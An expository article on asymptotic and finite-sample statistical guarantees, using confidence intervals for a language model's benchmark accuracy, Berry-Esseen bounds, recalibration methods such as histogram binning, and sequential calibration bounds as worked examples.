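# Asymptotic and finite-sample guarantees in statistical learning: what they say about one use of a method

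## What a guarantee about a statistical method says

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use limited data to draw conclusions about things they cannot observe directly. Another batch of data would have led to a somewhat different conclusion, so any single conclusion may be wrong. For many methods, researchers have proved theorems, called guarantees, about how often the method errs or how large its errors can be. An asymptotic guarantee describes the limit as the amount of data grows without bound, while a finite-sample guarantee holds at every sample size the theorem covers. Both kinds usually describe an average over many uses of the method, but the person who relies on a guarantee has only one dataset and one result. Statisticians disagree about how useful the guarantee is to that person.

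### A benchmark and an unknown accuracy

A tester wants to know how accurately a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) answers a certain kind of question. The tester gives the model a benchmark of n yes/no questions with known answers and marks each reply right or wrong. With n = 100, the model gets 88 right. The tester must report the model's accuracy with a 95% interval, a range that should show how far the true accuracy might be from 88%.

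*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a model's true accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these 100 questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the benchmark, so an interval for it must also allow for the chance involved in which questions were drawn. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work. People who quote a benchmark score mostly want to say something about questions beyond the benchmark, so true accuracy will mean generalized accuracy here, written θ.

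The 100 marks are the sample. A distribution gives each possible observation its probability, and for right-or-wrong marks it depends on one number, θ, the probability that a mark is "right". The usual statistical model treats the marks as independent draws from one such distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this a common assumption and show where it fails, for instance when several questions concern the same passage of text. An estimator is a rule that turns the sample into a guess. Here the estimator of θ is the share of right answers, which gives θ̂ = 0.88. The guess varies from sample to sample. A model with a true accuracy of 0.85 would score 88 or better on about a quarter of 100-question benchmarks.

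The Wald interval, the usual textbook choice, extends 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n) to either side of θ̂. For 88 right out of 100 it is [0.816, 0.944]. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. As n grows, the distribution of an average, suitably rescaled, approaches the normal distribution, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. Rakhlin (2024), in *Mathematical Statistics*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that the theorem is about the limit, but people apply its conclusion at finite n.

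Other intervals are also labelled 95%. The Wilson interval pulls the centre towards one half, as if the tester had seen about four extra answers, two right and two wrong, and gives [0.802, 0.930]. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of every possible score and gives [0.800, 0.936]. The choice of interval matters more when data are scarce. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compares intervals for an estimated rate of 0.88. With 300 cases, the Wald interval is [0.843, 0.917] and the Wilson interval is [0.838, 0.912]. With 30 cases, they are [0.763, 0.996] and [0.719, 0.955], and their lower ends differ by more than four percentage points.

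Samples of that size are common. Bowyer and colleagues list a mathematics competition set with 15 problems, a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fell into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports intervals of roughly 2 to 4 points either side of the score for sets of 660 and 855 questions, and switches to the Wilson interval for a set of 60 coding tasks.

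### Coverage, prediction sets and calibration

Coverage is the probability that the interval a method produces contains the true value. If many testers each drew a fresh set of 100 questions from the same population and applied the same formula, the coverage would be the long-run share of their intervals that contain the true accuracy θ. The intervals would vary from tester to tester, but θ would not. The nominal level is the coverage that the method's designer advertises, in this case 95%. A confidence interval is an interval for an unknown fixed quantity, built by a procedure with a stated coverage.

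An interval's coverage can be far from its nominal level. If θ is 0.95 and the benchmark has only 10 questions, the model answers all ten correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. When it does, θ̂ is 1, the square root in the Wald formula is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which misses 0.95. The coverage of this "95%" interval is about 40%. Its coverage still tends to 95% as n grows, as it does for any accuracy strictly between 0 and 1.

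Some users care less about estimating θ than about predicting the outcome of a new case. A prediction set is a set of values that should contain that outcome. For a yes/no question, it can be {yes}, {no}, or, when the method cannot rule out either answer, {yes, no}. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, distinguishes prediction sets, which are for individual outcomes, from confidence intervals, which are for population quantities such as θ. The coverage of a prediction set is the probability that it contains the right answer. High coverage alone does not make a method useful, since a method that always returns {yes, no} has 100% coverage.

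A model may also attach a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, answers given a probability of 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 70% and 620 are right, the gap at that level is 8 percentage points.

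The word "calibration" has two uses. In Hulsman's thesis it means adjusting a trained model with labelled data kept out of training, called the calibration set. In forecasting it means the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model adjusted in the first sense can still give forecasts that do not match frequencies, and a procedure for prediction sets may use a calibration set without producing any probability. Bowyer and colleagues extend the second sense to intervals and call calibration poor where coverage falls below the nominal level, though "coverage" is the plainer word for this.

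### What a limit leaves open

If an error tends to zero as the sample grows, then for any tolerance there is a sample size beyond which the error stays within it, but the limit alone does not give that size. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam's remark that limit theorems "are logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer gives the example of an estimator that equals 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and equals a standard estimate from then on. It has the same limiting behavior as the standard estimator.

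Researchers often prove not only that an error shrinks to zero but also how fast it shrinks, which is called its rate. A rate helps, but it doesn't determine how large the error is at a given sample size. Suppose the coverage of one method misses the nominal level by 5/√n percentage points, and the coverage of another misses it by 500/√n. Both errors vanish at the same rate, but the second is 100 times as large as the first at the same n.

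| n | 5/√n | 500/√n | 500/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

With 100 questions, an error of 0.5 points means that a 95% interval has coverage of at least 94.5%, which hardly anyone would mind. An error of 50 points can mean coverage of 45%, which is useless. The tester with the worse method would need a million questions to match the accuracy the better method reaches with 100, because at a 1/√n rate, a constant 100 times larger requires 10,000 times as much data. Theorists often leave the constant out and write such a result as O(1/√n), meaning that for large enough n the error is at most some constant times 1/√n. The last column of the table shows that a faster rate does not guarantee a smaller error, since 500/n is larger than 5/√n at every n below 10,000.

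Statisticians prove limit theorems because they lead to approximate tests and confidence regions where exact ones are unavailable, and because they allow theorists to compare the quality of procedures (van der Vaart, 2012, *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on asymptotic statistics). *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Balakrishnan, 2020) adds that a limit often yields a very precise prediction. The finite-sample alternative is typically a tail bound, an upper bound on the probability of a large error, which may be well above the true probability.

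### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Song (2026) writes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that a guarantee about a test's error rate specifies a sample-size regime, a class of distributions and any conditioning. These three items and speed give four questions to ask about any guarantee.

The Wald interval's coverage guarantee holds in the limit, as the sample size n goes to infinity. *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) defines a stronger property, finite-sample validity, as coverage of at least the nominal level at every n and for every distribution in the class under study. The Clopper–Pearson interval has this property for binary data.

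A guarantee applies to a particular set of distributions. Student's interval for an average has exactly its nominal coverage at every n if the data follow a normal distribution. Distribution-free guarantees hold for any distribution, as long as the data are independent draws from it or are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Song warns that an "asymptotically distribution-free" statistic is distribution-free only in the limit. Convergence to a limit can also have a different speed for each distribution or one speed for all of them. For answers to yes/no questions, Derumigny and colleagues proved that no interval method can keep its coverage at or above the nominal level at every n and also converge to that level at one speed for all accuracies.

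The guarantee for the tester's confidence interval averages over imaginary repetitions of the whole benchmark. The usual guarantee for prediction sets is marginal coverage, which Hulsman defines as an average over both the random calibration set and the random new case. An average can hide poor coverage on some kinds of question. If one question in five is hard, and a method's sets contain the right answer for every easy question but for only half of the hard ones, its overall coverage is still 90%.

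The rate at which the error shrinks matters, and so does the constant. When coverage never drops below the nominal level, its excess above that level matters, because it usually means the interval is wider than necessary.

| Method | At which n | For which distributions | Average over | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald interval | In the limit | Each accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 | Repeated sets of n questions | None from the limit alone |
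| Clopper–Pearson interval | Every n | Every accuracy | Repeated sets of n questions | No shortfall; coverage often above 95% |
| Prediction set with marginal coverage | Every n | Every distribution, for independent or exchangeable data | Calibration set and new case | No shortfall; the size of the excess needs its own proof |

### Three views of what a guarantee is worth

People who agree on every entry in that table still disagree about what the tester should conclude from it. Many statisticians treat a limit as a useful approximation to what happens at the actual n, and check it by simulation when in doubt. Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, calls an asymptotic framework a model of finite samples, valuable and fallible like other models. A blog post, notstatschat's *Nine and sixty ways*, describes choosing an infinite sequence as a way to replace the real question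 with an easier one that has much the same answer.

Others accept only bounds that hold at the actual sample size, because a method whose error tends to the lowest achievable level can still do badly on every dataset anyone will ever collect. Rakhlin bases a course on such bounds and acknowledges that they come with somewhat wider intervals and stronger assumptions about the data.

A third group objects that both kinds of theorem describe the intervals other testers would have obtained, while this tester wants to know about the one interval computed from 88 right answers. This group prefers a credible interval, which contains θ with 95% probability given the observed data and a prior (a distribution that expresses what the tester believed about θ beforehand). Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

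## The case for limit theorems: how coverage error is shown to vanish

Some statisticians treat limits as approximations for finite samples. Reid (2003), in *Asymptotics and the Theory of Inference*, argues that having a finite sample means only that the approximation might be inaccurate, which a statistician can check wherever it matters. The best-known product of this approach is the standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is called the Wald interval for yes/no data.

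### Why the coverage tends to 95%

A single mark on the benchmark has standard deviation σ = √(θ(1 − θ)). The tester does not know θ, so they estimate σ by σ̂ = √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)) and use σ̂/√n as the standard error. The interval contains θ exactly when T = √n(θ̂ − θ)/σ̂ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so the coverage is the probability that it does. T is the product of Z = √n(θ̂ − θ)/σ and the ratio σ/σ̂. In the lecture notes *Mathematische Statistiek*, Van der Vaart (1995) finds the limit of each factor and then combines the limits.

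By the law of large numbers, the average θ̂ of n independent draws approaches the true mean θ, meaning that for any tolerance ε, the probability that θ̂ is off by more than ε tends to zero as n grows. For yes/no marks the proof takes one line. θ̂ has variance σ²/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(nε²). Because √(x(1 − x)) is continuous, σ̂ also approaches σ, and the ratio σ/σ̂ approaches 1 as long as σ is not zero. The Chebyshev bound still depends on n. With θ = 0.88, n = 100 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.42, while the actual probability is about 0.09.

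By the central limit theorem, the probability that Z is at most x tends to Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The usual proof uses the characteristic function, the average of e^(itZ), which determines a distribution and turns a sum of independent terms into a product. For one mark, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and divided by √n, the characteristic function is 1 − t²/(2n) plus a remainder much smaller than 1/n. The product of n such factors tends to e^(−t²/2), the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. This limit doesn't depend on n or on anything about the marks beyond the mean and variance used to rescale them. The main effect of the remainder is proportional to the skewness of the marks divided by √n, so Z usually approaches the normal distribution more slowly when the marks are skewed than when they are symmetric.

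Slutsky's theorem combines the two results. If one factor has a normal limit and the other approaches 1, their product has the same normal limit. To see why, suppose σ/σ̂ lies between 0.99 and 1.01, as it does with probability tending to 1. Then T is within ±1.96 whenever Z is within ±1.94, and outside ±1.96 whenever Z is outside ±1.98. In the limit, Z has a 94.8% chance of falling within ±1.94 and a 95.2% chance of falling within ±1.98, so the limiting coverage lies between these figures. The same argument works for any range around 1, however narrow, so the coverage must tend to Φ(1.96) − Φ(−1.96), or 95%.

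The conclusion does not bound the coverage error at any particular n. The proof shows that σ/σ̂ will eventually be within 1% of its limit, but not how large n must be for this to happen, and it does not bound the remainder in the central limit theorem. It also fixes θ before n grows, so the speed of convergence may depend on θ.

### A bound that contains n

In the early 1940s Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently proved how far the distribution of Z can be from the normal. For every x and every n,

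|P(Z ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · ρ/(σ³√n),

where ρ is the third absolute moment, the average of |X − θ|³ for a single mark X, and C is one constant for all distributions. The ratio ρ/σ³ is never below 1, and it is large for lopsided or heavy-tailed data. For yes/no marks, Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, give it as (θ² + (1 − θ)²)/√(θ(1 − θ)).

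Esseen's first value of C was 7.59. For a model with accuracy 0.5 and 100 questions, this gives a bound of 0.76, which is useless for a difference between two probabilities. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities*, lowered C to 0.4748, which reduces the bound to about 0.05. With the same C and accuracy 0.95, the bound is about 0.20. The table compares the bound with the largest gap between the two distribution functions, calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

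| True accuracy θ | ρ/σ³ | Bound at n = 100 | Actual largest gap at n = 100 | n at which the bound falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.040 | about 2,250 |
| 0.88 | 2.43 | 0.115 | 0.076 | about 13,300 |
| 0.95 | 4.15 | 0.197 | 0.116 | about 38,900 |

At accuracy 0.5 the bound is nearly exact. The gap there between the distribution function and the normal curve arises because scores are whole numbers. A score of exactly 50 has probability 0.08, so the distribution function jumps by 0.08 at 50, while the normal curve rises smoothly through the middle of the jump.

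The bound is much less informative for coverage. An interval has two ends, so the error can be up to twice the bound. If the tester knew σ, the bound would guarantee coverage of at least 85.5% for θ = 0.5 and at least 56% for θ = 0.95. The exact coverage is 94.3% and 96.6%. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number would not raise the guarantee to 95% at this sample size. Even in the best case, with ρ/σ³ equal to 1, twice the bound is 0.095, more than the 0.05 error a 95% interval allows. The bound cannot guarantee 95% coverage for any multiplier until n reaches 361, or about 6,200 when θ is 0.95.

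The tester does not know σ, however, and the bound concerns only Z, so it leaves out the error from estimating σ, which can be larger. For θ = 0.95 and n = 100, using σ̂ in place of σ lowers the exact coverage from 96.6% to 87.7%. Derumigny and colleagues account for both errors by widening the standard interval, using explicit bounds on the distance from the normal limit. Their interval has at least nominal coverage at every n, assuming a limit on the kurtosis of the data, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The widening vanishes as n grows.

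The best Berry-Esseen constant proved so far for every n and every distribution is 0.4690, and Esseen showed in 1956 that no value below about 0.4097 can work. For data with only two possible values, Schulz proved in 2016 that 0.4097 holds at every n, which lowers the tester's bound at θ = 0.95 from 0.197 to 0.170. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 holds for all distributions once n reaches 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉. That threshold, which He and Cheng did not try to minimize, has about 43 quadrillion digits. The theorem settles a mathematical question, but it also shows that a guarantee "for sufficiently large n" can have little practical use even when the n is explicit.

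### Approximation without a limit

Le Cam called limit theorems "logically devoid of content" about any particular n in a book where he proved many of them. In the same passage, which Geyer quotes, he wrote that limit theorems can suggest approaches, but that the user must then check how those approaches perform "on the case at hand". He tried to state his results so that they could later become approximation results. But the error bounds he could obtain were too often "too crude and cumbersome" to be useful, so he let n tend to infinity and asked readers to think in terms of approximation.

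Geyer develops this idea as "no n" asymptotics. The argument starts from the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed data, seen as a function of the unknown θ. For 88 right answers out of 100, it is 88 ln θ + 12 ln(1 − θ), plus a constant. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which this function peaks, here 0.88. Geyer shows that if the log likelihood is close to a quadratic function whose curvature is the same for every sample, the estimate is close to normally distributed. The argument requires neither a growing sample nor independent data. Geyer thinks this suits many real problems better, since a dataset on all the school districts of Minnesota, for example, cannot naturally grow to infinity.

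The tester can check the quadratic approximation by looking at the log likelihood at the ends of the standard interval. If the log likelihood were exactly quadratic, it would be 1.96²/2 = 1.92 below its peak at both ends. With 50 right answers out of 100, it is 1.96 below at each end, so the approximation is excellent. With 88 right, it is only 1.50 below at the lower end, 0.816, and 2.93 below at the upper end, 0.944. The upper end therefore fits the data less well than the lower end, which the symmetric interval ignores. A better interval would keep every θ at which the log likelihood is within 1.92 of its peak, which gives [0.807, 0.934].

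Like the Wilson interval, this likelihood interval has coverage that tends to 95%. Reid points out that the three statistics behind such intervals have equivalent limits, so the choice among them must rest on something else. Asymptotic theory can help with that choice if it keeps the next terms of the approximation. Those higher-order calculations favor the likelihood version, and Reid reports that it also gave the most accurate p-values in a large number of numerical studies. Theorists can therefore study and reduce the error that Le Cam's remark leaves open at a given n, though the improved formulas are also approximations.

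### The choice of infinite sequence

A limit theorem treats the actual dataset as one member of an infinite sequence of datasets, and the data don't determine the rest of the sequence. On his blog notstatschat, Thomas Lumley argues that some choices of sequence are more helpful than others, but none is more correct. His example is a clinical trial with 1,000 patients, a treatment that multiplies the risk by 0.7, and a 90% chance of detecting that effect. As the trial grows, a theorist can keep the effect fixed, so that the chance of detecting it tends to 100%, or keep the chance at 90% and let the effect shrink. Lumley prefers the shrinking effect because real trials are barely large enough, and a useful abstraction should keep that feature.

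The same choice arises with the benchmark. Suppose a model has accuracy θ = 0.95, so the tester expects 5 wrong answers out of n = 100. If θ stays at 0.95 as n grows, the number of wrong answers is approximately normal. If θ rises with n so that the expected number of wrong answers stays at 5, the limit is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Both sequences include the actual case. The exact probability of at most 5 wrong answers is 0.616. The Poisson approximation also gives 0.616, while the normal approximation gives 0.500, or 0.591 with the usual correction for whole numbers. Zolotukhin and colleagues describe a proof that uses the Poisson distribution in the same way when one of the two outcomes is rare.

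In *Which infinite sequence?*, Lumley considers studies with two samples, of sizes m and n. Theorists often assume that m/n converges to a constant, although a real study has only one m and one n. The assumption doesn't change the approximation for the actual pair as long as the ratio stays within fixed limits and the sample sizes only measure the amount of information. But if m counts babies and n counts deliveries, the ratio reflects how common twins are, and the assumption may be substantive.

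A badly chosen sequence can make a poor method look good. Clifton mentions "superefficient" estimators, which look very good under standard limit theory, although statisticians know that they perform badly in finite samples. A framework in which the unknown parameter moves as n grows describes them more realistically. The analyst therefore has to explain why the chosen sequence resembles the data.

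### What the approach offers a user

The standard interval needs only an estimate and its standard error, and the proof above covers far more than yes/no marks. Van der Vaart requires an estimator whose error, multiplied by √n, has a normal limit, and an estimate of that limit's variance that approaches the true value. Averages of any data with finite variance qualify, and so do maximum likelihood estimates in most standard models. Reid lists exceptions, such as models where the unknown is the endpoint of a distribution or where the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. Derumigny and colleagues note that methods with exactly the right coverage at every n exist only in very particular cases.

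Intervals based on limits are also usually short. With 88 right answers out of 100, the standard interval extends 6.4 points to either side of the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple tail bound for data between 0 and 1, gives an interval that extends 13.6 points, and it would need about 455 questions to give one as short as the standard interval. The advantage is smaller where an exact method exists. For the tester's data, the Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage and is only about one point wider in total than the standard interval.

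Users can also check the approximation by simulation. The tester chooses a value for the true accuracy, such as 0.88, generates 10,000 benchmarks of 100 marks each, computes the interval for each, and counts how many intervals contain 0.88. The result has a random error of about 0.2 percentage points. Lumley's *Simulations and modes of convergence* (2016) warns against the common habit of reporting the mean and standard deviation of the simulated estimates. The limit theorem concerns probabilities, and an estimator can be approximately normal without having a finite mean. In logistic regression, for example, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite with positive probability at every n. Coverage, the median and other quantiles are the right things to compare.

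Since the true θ is unknown, Geyer recommends the parametric bootstrap, which generates the artificial datasets from the fitted model. In one of Geyer's examples, on the heritability of a trait among related individuals, the standard approximation was slightly off with 500 individuals and the bootstrap corrected it. With 2,000 individuals the bootstrap gave no improvement. Geyer admits that the argument is partly circular, because the only justification for the bootstrap is itself asymptotic. But a computer can calculate the coverage at any particular θ as accurately as the user likes, whatever the sample size. The tester can therefore repeat the simulation for accuracies from 0.80 to 0.95 and see how much the coverage varies. The calculated coverage still depends on the model that generates the marks. If ten of the benchmark's questions concern the same passage of text, a simulation with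 independent marks will overstate the interval's coverage.

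## How calibration error is shown to vanish, and what that says about one forecast

The tester's interval describes a whole benchmark, but a user who sees a probability of 70% beside one of the model's answers wants to know how far to trust that figure. Theorists have proved that some methods drive calibration error to zero, and the proofs cover two settings. In the first, a developer corrects a trained model with n labelled examples from the same population as future cases. In the second, a forecaster announces probabilities one after another, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

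### Recalibrating a model on labelled data

A model's raw scores rarely match frequencies, so the developer uses a calibration set to learn a rule that turns each score into a better probability. For a new case with a yes/no outcome, the error is the gap between the probability the rule assigns and the frequency of "yes" among all cases assigned the same probability. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) call a recalibration method distribution-free asymptotically calibrated if there are a fixed α below one half and a sequence εₙ tending to zero such that, for every calibration set size n, every model and every data distribution, this error is at most εₙ with probability at least 1 − α.

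As n grows, εₙ shrinks but α does not. With α = 0.1, a method can meet the definition and still give one new case in ten a probability that is wrong by any amount, however large the calibration set. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which a model outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the rest, and the matching frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. At α = 0.1, the model qualifies with ε = 0.1, because nine cases in ten are off by only that much. Someone who receives the forecast 0.8 gets a probability that is off by 0.2, and the model would still qualify if it were off by 0.7. The paper therefore also uses a stricter property, conditional calibration, which requires that with probability 1 − α over calibration sets, every output is within ε of its frequency at once.

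### Why Platt scaling and temperature scaling fail

Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two of the most popular recalibration methods, cannot meet even the weaker definition. Platt scaling converts the model's score to a probability using a logistic curve with two fitted parameters, and temperature scaling fits only one. Both curves are strictly increasing, so they never give two different scores the same output.

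Suppose a model's scores have so many decimal places that no score ever occurs twice, and the answer at every score is right half the time. In a second setup, a coin flip has fixed in advance whether the answer at each score is right or wrong. The developer cannot tell the two setups apart, because each score in the calibration set occurs only once. In the second setup, the true frequency of right answers at a new score is either 0 or 1, and the calibration set contains no information about which. If the allowed error is below 0.5, no output can be close enough to both 0 and 1, so the method fails on about half of all new cases, far more than α = 0.1 permits. A larger calibration set does not help, since the next score is still new.

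Gupta and colleagues prove the general result using confidence intervals. If a strictly rising curve were calibrated to within εₙ, its output plus or minus εₙ would be a distribution-free confidence interval for the frequency at that score. They show that any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability 1 − α, so it cannot be narrow for every distribution. This gives the bound 2εₙ ≥ 0.5 − α, so at α = 0.1 the allowed error can never fall below 0.2. This is weaker than the 0.5 in the example, but it still rules out a limit of zero.

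The theorem concerns the worst distribution, and it would be strange for neighbouring scores to have unrelated true frequencies. If the true frequency follows a logistic curve, Platt scaling will find it. But the developer is then assuming a logistic curve, and that assumption can fail in ordinary ways. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only four possible scores in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with infinite data, because no logistic curve passes through the four true frequencies.

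### The bound for binning

Histogram binning avoids the impossibility result by giving many cases the same output. The developer sorts the n calibration scores, divides them into B equal-sized bins, and outputs for each bin the share of "yes" labels in it. With fixed marks at every score, each bin contains about as many right answers as wrong ones, so binning outputs roughly 0.5 everywhere. That output is well calibrated because about half the cases that receive it are right, but the user learns almost nothing from it about any one case, whose true frequency is 0 or 1.

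The error bound takes two steps. Consider one bin with m calibration points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the share of "yes" labels misses the bin's true frequency by more than ε to at most 2e^(−2mε²). With B bins, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of the B separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives 2Be^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives

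ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2m)).

Gupta and Ramdas prove the formula with m = ⌊n/B⌋ − 1, the number of points per bin after leaving out those that mark the boundaries. The same data determine both the boundaries and the shares, a difficulty that earlier proofs avoided by splitting the calibration set in two. Gupta and Ramdas instead show that once the boundary points are fixed and left out, the points inside a bin still behave like independent draws from it.

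For 1,000 points in 10 bins with α = 0.1, m is 99 and ln(200) is 5.30, so ε = √(5.30/198) = 0.164. With probability at least 90% over calibration sets, all ten outputs are within about 16 percentage points of their true frequencies. In that case, an output of 0.70 corresponds to a frequency between 0.54 and 0.86. With 10,000 points the bound is 0.052, and with 100,000 it is 0.016. The formula gives a finite-sample guarantee at every n, and for a fixed number of bins it also proves that the error vanishes as n grows.

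The true error is usually smaller than the guaranteed bound. If a bin's true frequency is 0.7, the share among 99 points has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments on credit-card defaults, with 10 bins, the unsplit method kept the error within 0.1 for 90% of test cases with about 500 calibration points. Their theorem requires 1,500 points to guarantee this, and 2,900 to guarantee an error within 0.1 for all ten bins at once. The gap between practice and proof was much larger for the method that splits the data, where 1,000 points were enough but the earlier proof required about 17,500.

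Using fewer bins tightens the bound on calibration error but makes the forecast less useful. With a single bin, about 150 points are enough to keep the error within 0.1, but every case receives the same probability. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 points and 22 for 20,000. Even a forecast with zero calibration error can be wrong for individual cases, as when a bin's forecast is 0.7 but half its cases have a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9.

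### How coarse the output must be

Other methods can provide a guarantee, but they must resemble binning. Rossellini and colleagues consider any procedure that takes n data points and returns a forecasting function. Suppose that, for every distribution, the function's expected calibration error (the average gap between forecast and frequency) is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. If c and δ are small and the inputs do not nearly determine the outcome, then with high probability the function takes at most n² different values on most cases. With 1,000 points, the limit is a million values, far more than the number of bins anyone would use. It still rules out such a guarantee for every procedure with a continuous output, including a neural network followed by Platt scaling. It also implies that no test can certify a small expected calibration error for an arbitrary continuous forecast.

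One response is to use a less demanding measure of calibration. Rossellini and colleagues note that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether the risk is above the threshold for treatment. They therefore measure the total error over ranges of forecasts instead of single values. This measure can be tested with data even when forecasts are continuous. They prove a distribution-free bound on it for isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the labels. The bound is (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n, which vanishes as n grows. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 it equals 1.10, which is uninformative because the measure cannot exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 at about 122,000 points.

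### Forecasting in sequence

So far the calibration set has resembled future cases, but a weather forecaster can't rely on this because the climate may change. Theorists model this as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability p, and at the same time an adversary who has seen all previous rounds chooses whether the event happens. For each value of p the forecaster used, we take the absolute difference between the number of events that occurred and the number that p predicts. The cumulative calibration error is the sum of these differences. Suppose it rains on 36 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast and on 36 of the 50 days with an 80% forecast. The forecasts predict 30 and 40 rainy days, so the differences are 6 and 4, and the cumulative error is 10, or 0.067 per day. The forecaster is calibrated in the limit if the error per day tends to zero, which happens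 whenever the cumulative error grows more slowly than T.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee that calibration error vanishes, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals had rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true". The forecaster must randomize. If an adversary who controlled the weather could predict the next forecast, it could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

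Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the probability of rain each day. The forecaster announces that probability, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds at most T/(2N) to the cumulative error. Chance adds more, since the number of rainy days differs from its expected value. If a forecast value is used on k days, the expected difference is at most √k/2, and over all N values the total is at most √(NT)/2. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the days over more values, which increases the error from chance. The two bounds are equal when N is T^(1/3), and their sum is then T^(2/3).

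This forecaster has an impossible advantage, which Hart removes with von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game with randomized strategies, if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, then the forecaster also has one strategy with the same guarantee against all of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error at or below T^(2/3) without knowing the adversary's plans. For T = one million and N = 100, the bound is 5,000 for rounding plus 5,000 for chance, an average of one percentage point per round. The bound has no unspecified constant, but the theorem only proves that the strategy exists, without constructing it. Other proofs supply explicit procedures with the same rate.

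### Exponents below two thirds

The exponent 2/3 went unimproved for more than two decades. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a smaller exponent is possible but did not give its value. Their proof is again a minimax proof. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, turned it into an algorithm whose running time grows as T^(7/2) log T. Leaving out constants, a million rounds would take about 2 × 10²² steps, or some 600,000 years at a billion steps a second. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288.

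| Result | Cumulative error | At T = one million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra: achievable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson: achievable | T^0.6629 | about 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues: unavoidable | T^0.5439 | about 1,800 |
| Fair coin flips: the older unavoidable error | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The new exponent reduces the figure for a million rounds by about 5%. Halving it would require T to be about 10⁸¹. Even the 5% depends on the omitted constant. Hart's bound has a constant of 1, so if the newer bound's constant is above about 1.05, the older guarantee is still better at a million rounds. The result matters because it narrows the range for the true exponent, which must now lie between 0.5439 and 0.6629.

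Calibration error also depends on how strictly one separates neighbouring forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) describes a sequence with equally many events and non-events. A forecaster who always announces 50% has zero error. If the forecaster announces a slightly different number near 50% each time, every round counts as a separate value and the error jumps to about T/2 over T rounds, although the forecasts have hardly changed. The smooth calibration error avoids this by letting errors at nearby values offset one another. Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that the best achievable smooth error grows as √T, up to constants. For a related measure, the total amount by which forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated, an explicit method keeps the error below 2√T + 1, which is 2,001 for a million rounds.

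### Forecasts that cancel past errors

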